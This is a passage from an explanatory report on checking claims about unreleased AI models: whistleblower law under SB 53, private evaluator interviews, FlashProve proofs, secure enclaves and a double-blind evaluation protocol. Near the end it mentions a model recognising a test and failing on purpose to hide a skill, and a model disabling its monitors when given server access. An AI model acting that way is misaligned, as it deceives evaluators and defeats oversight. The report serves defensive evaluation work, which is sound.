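| An outside evaluator such as METR | Whatever the company has authorised | None under SB 53 |
| A journalist | Anything the employee chooses to reveal | None under SB 53 |

Suppose a safety researcher discovers that her company has told California its monitors cover every training run, when they cover only half. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk can violate SB 53, so the law would protect her if she told the attorney general, but not if she told Axios. If the company had only described its monitoring vaguely, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the gap in monitoring created a catastrophic danger, and the existence of a very capable model would not be enough by itself.

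An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that their report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. In a case like Korbak's, this could force a company to explain a dismissal in court. But talking to METR is not a protected report, so he would need to show that he had also raised a qualifying danger with a manager or an official.

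SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors of reports every quarter. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised totals of employee reports each year. These totals could show whether employees are using their rights, but not which company or model the reports are about.

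A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover reports to regulators, Congress or a supervisor about breaches of federal law and substantial, specific dangers from AI to public safety, public health or national security. Companies could not use employment agreements to waive these rights, and an employee who won a retaliation case could get their job back with double back pay. Congress has not passed the bill, and if it doesn't do so before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

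Adding Congress as a recipient of reports would help legislators, who now depend heavily on press reports and company letters. Neither the bill nor SB 53 would generally protect the people who spoke to Axios, with good reason, because a law that let every employee publish whatever seemed dangerous could expose security weaknesses or trade secrets. But official channels work only if the officials who receive a report can understand it and act on it.

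### Private interviews with evaluators

Evaluators can interview staff without asking them to speak publicly. METR has sought private interviews since its first review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, when it wanted to hear from employees who had not seen the company's written answers. Employees may repeat the official answer if they have read it, or leave out a disagreement if their manager is listening. METR disclosed that it had completed only one interview, so readers could see how little independent checking it had done.

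Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Private interviews with staff are one of the best ways to achieve this, because staff can point out a document or test that an evaluator would not have known to request. Having company employees watch evaluators at work, a measure that Reuters reported was under discussion, would make these interviews much less useful.

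Someone interviewed in private may still be identified once the interview is used in a published review. Anthropic could redact METR's November review, so it had a chance to read the text before publication. With only about fifteen interviewees, a colleague might recognise who had made a particular remark. Evaluators can reduce this risk by combining several people's accounts, but readers then lose the details that would help them judge each one.

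METR's right to disclose redactions also doesn't fully cover limits on interviews, because information from a refused interview never reaches the draft. Evaluators should be free to publish how many interviews they requested, how many the company refused and whether anyone else from the company was present. These details would not reveal a trade secret or identify an employee.

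## Cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware: checking claims without seeing the model

Outsiders who learn about an unreleased model from employees, evaluators or companies have to trust their source. Some claims should need less trust. For example, anyone with the model and the test requests could check a company's report that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests. But the company won't share the weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to share the requests because the company might train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods handled this problem badly, particularly in protecting evaluators.

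### What FlashProve proves

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that someone who sends a question to an AI service can't tell which model answered, because a routing service may have substituted a cheaper one or an attacker may have altered the reply. With FlashProve, a company commits to a model and then proves that a reply came from it.

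The simplest commitment is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file that matches or work out the file from its hash. A company that publishes the hash of its weights therefore can't later pass off a different model as the one it committed to. FlashProve uses a more elaborate commitment that also lets the company prove claims about the weights without revealing them.

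The proof is of a type called a zkSNARK. The "zk" stands for zero-knowledge, meaning that the checker learns that the statement is true but nothing more about the weights. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The company converts the model into a version that calculates only with whole numbers. Ordinary models round their results in ways that vary with the hardware and the order of operations, so they don't give one exact answer to prove.
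2. The company commits to the weights.
3. After the model replies, the company encodes the intermediate numbers of the calculation with a lot of redundancy, and commits to the encoded version too.
4. A hash of that second commitment determines which encoded entries the company must reveal, so the company can't pick convenient ones. The checker tests whether those entries fit the prompt, the reply and the committed weights.

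A spot check is enough because the redundancy makes a single false number corrupt much of the encoded version. If it corrupted half the entries, the chance of 100 random checks all missing it would be (1/2)^100, or about one in 10^30. The company also mixes in random numbers so that the revealed entries don't expose the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model, which anyone can download. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the commitment took about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100 chip then proved about 110 tokens (fragments of text) per second. Each proof was about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 20 seconds. The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according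 to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

Proving a reply still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it. That is far too much for proving everything a company's staff do with a model, but manageable for a test. At 110 tokens per second, one chip would take about 25 hours to produce proofs for 10,000 questions of about 1,000 tokens each.

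### Short replies and a slightly different model

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, points out that a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the most likely next one after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. That is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, but of little use for an agent that works for hours, which is how companies use their best internal models. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard, and if someone cuts a reply short, the shortened version still passes.

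The whole-number version also differs slightly from the original model. Solberg notes that it chose a different next token from the 16-bit version at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if the differences were independent, a 50-token reply from the two versions would match only about 3% of the time (0.932^50). Many of the differences may be harmless, but unless staff also use the whole-number version, the evaluator is testing a slightly different model from the one they use.

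Solberg's own system, Sable, proves whole replies and handles up to 16,384 tokens. Proving replies takes 41 to 50 times as much computation as generating them. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and he estimates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. It therefore suits models that anyone can download, which outsiders can already test.

FlashProve's security rests on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers (Razzaq, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, 2026). The team proved the protocol's guarantees in Lean, the language used for the Riemann proof, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. A bug in the program that checks proofs could let a false one through, and a bug in the program that writes them, which hasn't been formally verified, could leak the model's weights. A company with a valuable unreleased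 model would probably worry most about such a leak. Neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve, according to Dmytro Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

FlashProve also does not let evaluators keep their questions secret from the company, which has to see each question to answer it and prove the answer.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave protects both sides. It is a part of a computer that runs code sealed off from the computer's owner and can show outsiders which code it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain how this works in *Double Blind Evals*. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. The chip encrypts everything in its working memory with a temporary key, so the owner can't read the data. It also signs a hash of the software it has loaded, producing a signed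 statement called an attestation. Anyone can compare the hash in the attestation with the hash of the program they expected.

An enclave slows the computation by less than 5%, so it adds far less overhead than a FlashProve proof, and it can run ordinary models without converting them. But users have to trust more people. The protection fails if the chip's secrets leak, if the manufacturer conspires with the cloud company, or if the approved software has a flaw. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's documentation excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from what its H100 enclave guards against. That exclusion matters if the company under test owns the building where the enclave is kept.

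### Google's double-blind test

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic, the UK's AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software. They used public stand-ins instead of real secrets: GPT-2, an old model, for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset for AISI's questions. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds of the 28-minute session. People spent the rest writing and approving the code.

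The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that was already publicly available but whose weights are secret. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, supplied prompts from a reserve that MLCommons, a benchmarking group, had never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own secret prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Both tests ran in an enclave on Google's cloud. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

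The procedure worked, but the technical report gives no score, so the public learned nothing new about how safe Gemini is. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in the verification. Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without inspecting all of it. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

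Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to certify the seal that was meant to keep Google out. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the result as cryptographic verification that both secrets stayed private. That claim seems too strong while the evaluator has to rely on Google for part of the verification. Using a different cloud company and an independent verification service would make it much more convincing. The pilot also used a single chip, while the largest models need many, and the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

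### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer has an unreleased model and an evaluator has 400 secret questions. They want to publish how many of the questions the model answers dangerously, without revealing the model to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. The steps below combine a hash commitment with an enclave to do this.

| Step | What happens | What the developer learns | What the evaluator learns | What the public learns |
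|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commit to the model | The developer publishes a hash of the weights and of the settings for running them | Nothing new | That the developer has committed to a model | The same |
| 2. Commit to the test | The evaluator adds a random number to the questions and scoring rules and publishes the hash | That the test is fixed | Nothing new | That the test is fixed |
| 3. Agree on a program | Both sides read and approve code that checks the two hashes, runs the test, releases only the score and deletes the rest | How the code treats the questions | How the code treats the weights | Nothing, unless they publish the code |
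| 4. Check the machine | The enclave signs a hash of its software, and each side compares it with the agreed program | That the machine runs the agreed program | The same | Nothing yet |
| 5. Load the secrets | Each side sends its files over an encrypted connection | At most, the size of the test | At most, the size of the model | Nothing |
| 6. Run and sign | The enclave signs the hashes of the model, test and program, together with the score | 37 dangerous answers out of 400 | The same | The same, once either side publishes it |

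The random number in step 2 stops the developer from guessing likely questions and checking whether their hash matches. When the evaluator retires the test, it can publish the questions and the random number, and anyone can then confirm that these are the questions it committed to.

A single score can take only 401 values, so it reveals less than nine bits of information about a model that may fill hundreds of gigabytes. Repeated runs reveal more, and they would also let the developer submit many variants and keep the one that happened to do best. Trask and colleagues cite a frontier lab that tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. The two sides should therefore fix the number of runs in advance, and the evaluator should be free to publish every score.

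Step 6 works only if a program can do the scoring. In the Google pilot, AVERI's staff judged the replies themselves. In a setup like that, an enclave could confirm that the replies were genuine, but the public would have to trust AVERI's judgement about which were harmful.

### What a signed score leaves open

The developer chooses which model to commit to, so it could submit last year's model and the signature would still be valid. To rule this out, someone, such as an evaluator working inside the company, has to compare the published hash with the hashes of the models that staff are using.

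Proving a random sample of replies could also help. Suppose the company had to log every internal reply and prove one in a thousand with something like FlashProve, without knowing in advance which ones. This would add about 7% to 9% to its GPU time. If another model had written 10,000 of the replies, the chance that the sample would miss all of them would be about 0.005% (0.999^10,000). But the check covers only logged replies, so a stronger model running on unlogged machines would go undetected.

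A valid score can also come from a poor test. The 37 dangerous answers might be only mildly dangerous, and a model that gives no dangerous answers might still disable its monitors when given a long task and access to the company's servers. Secrecy makes a poor test harder to spot, because other experts can't criticise questions they haven't seen.

The signature also doesn't show that the model performed as well as it could. Secret questions keep a developer from training on the answers, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Mythos Preview sometimes seemed to. It might then hide a dangerous skill by failing on purpose. Evaluators look for this by examining the model's internal activity or retraining it briefly. They could do both in an enclave if the developer approved the code, but these tests are riskier for the developer because the results could reveal how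 the model works.

Most of the danger from internal use depends on things outside the weights. Outsiders can't learn from a score whether staff let the model edit training code, or whether anyone responds when a monitor raises an alert. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the hacking test continue, a decision that even a perfect proof of which model was running would not have changed.

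### Trade-secret disputes these tools could narrow

These tools help most when both sides agree on a calculation but not on who may see the numbers that go into it. Companies have worried that an evaluator who works inside one developer could carry its secrets to another. An evaluator who receives only a score learns few secrets, so companies have less reason to bar one team from testing several of them. Government testers could also keep their test questions classified. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

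An enclave could also have reduced the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic. The company could have loaded its benchmark scores and computing records into the enclave, which would have run METR's calculations and published the results. Readers would then have known that the results followed from the records, but they would still have had to trust that the records were true. No calculation could have confirmed METR's judgement of how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

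The dispute over the withheld cryptographic attacks is harder to settle. An outsider could create a fresh key and ask OpenAI or Anthropic to break it. Breaking the key would prove that the company has a working attack without revealing the method. But the test would expose which algorithm is weak, which both companies have chosen to hide, and it would work only if the attack is already practical.

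A much easier step would be for a company to publish a hash of its model with every announced result and again in any later system card. Outsiders could then match an unnamed model, such as the one behind the unit distance result, to the product it became, and the hash would reveal almost nothing else. This would work only if the model had not changed, because even slight retraining produces a completely different hash. Readers would then again need the company to explain how the two versions are related.
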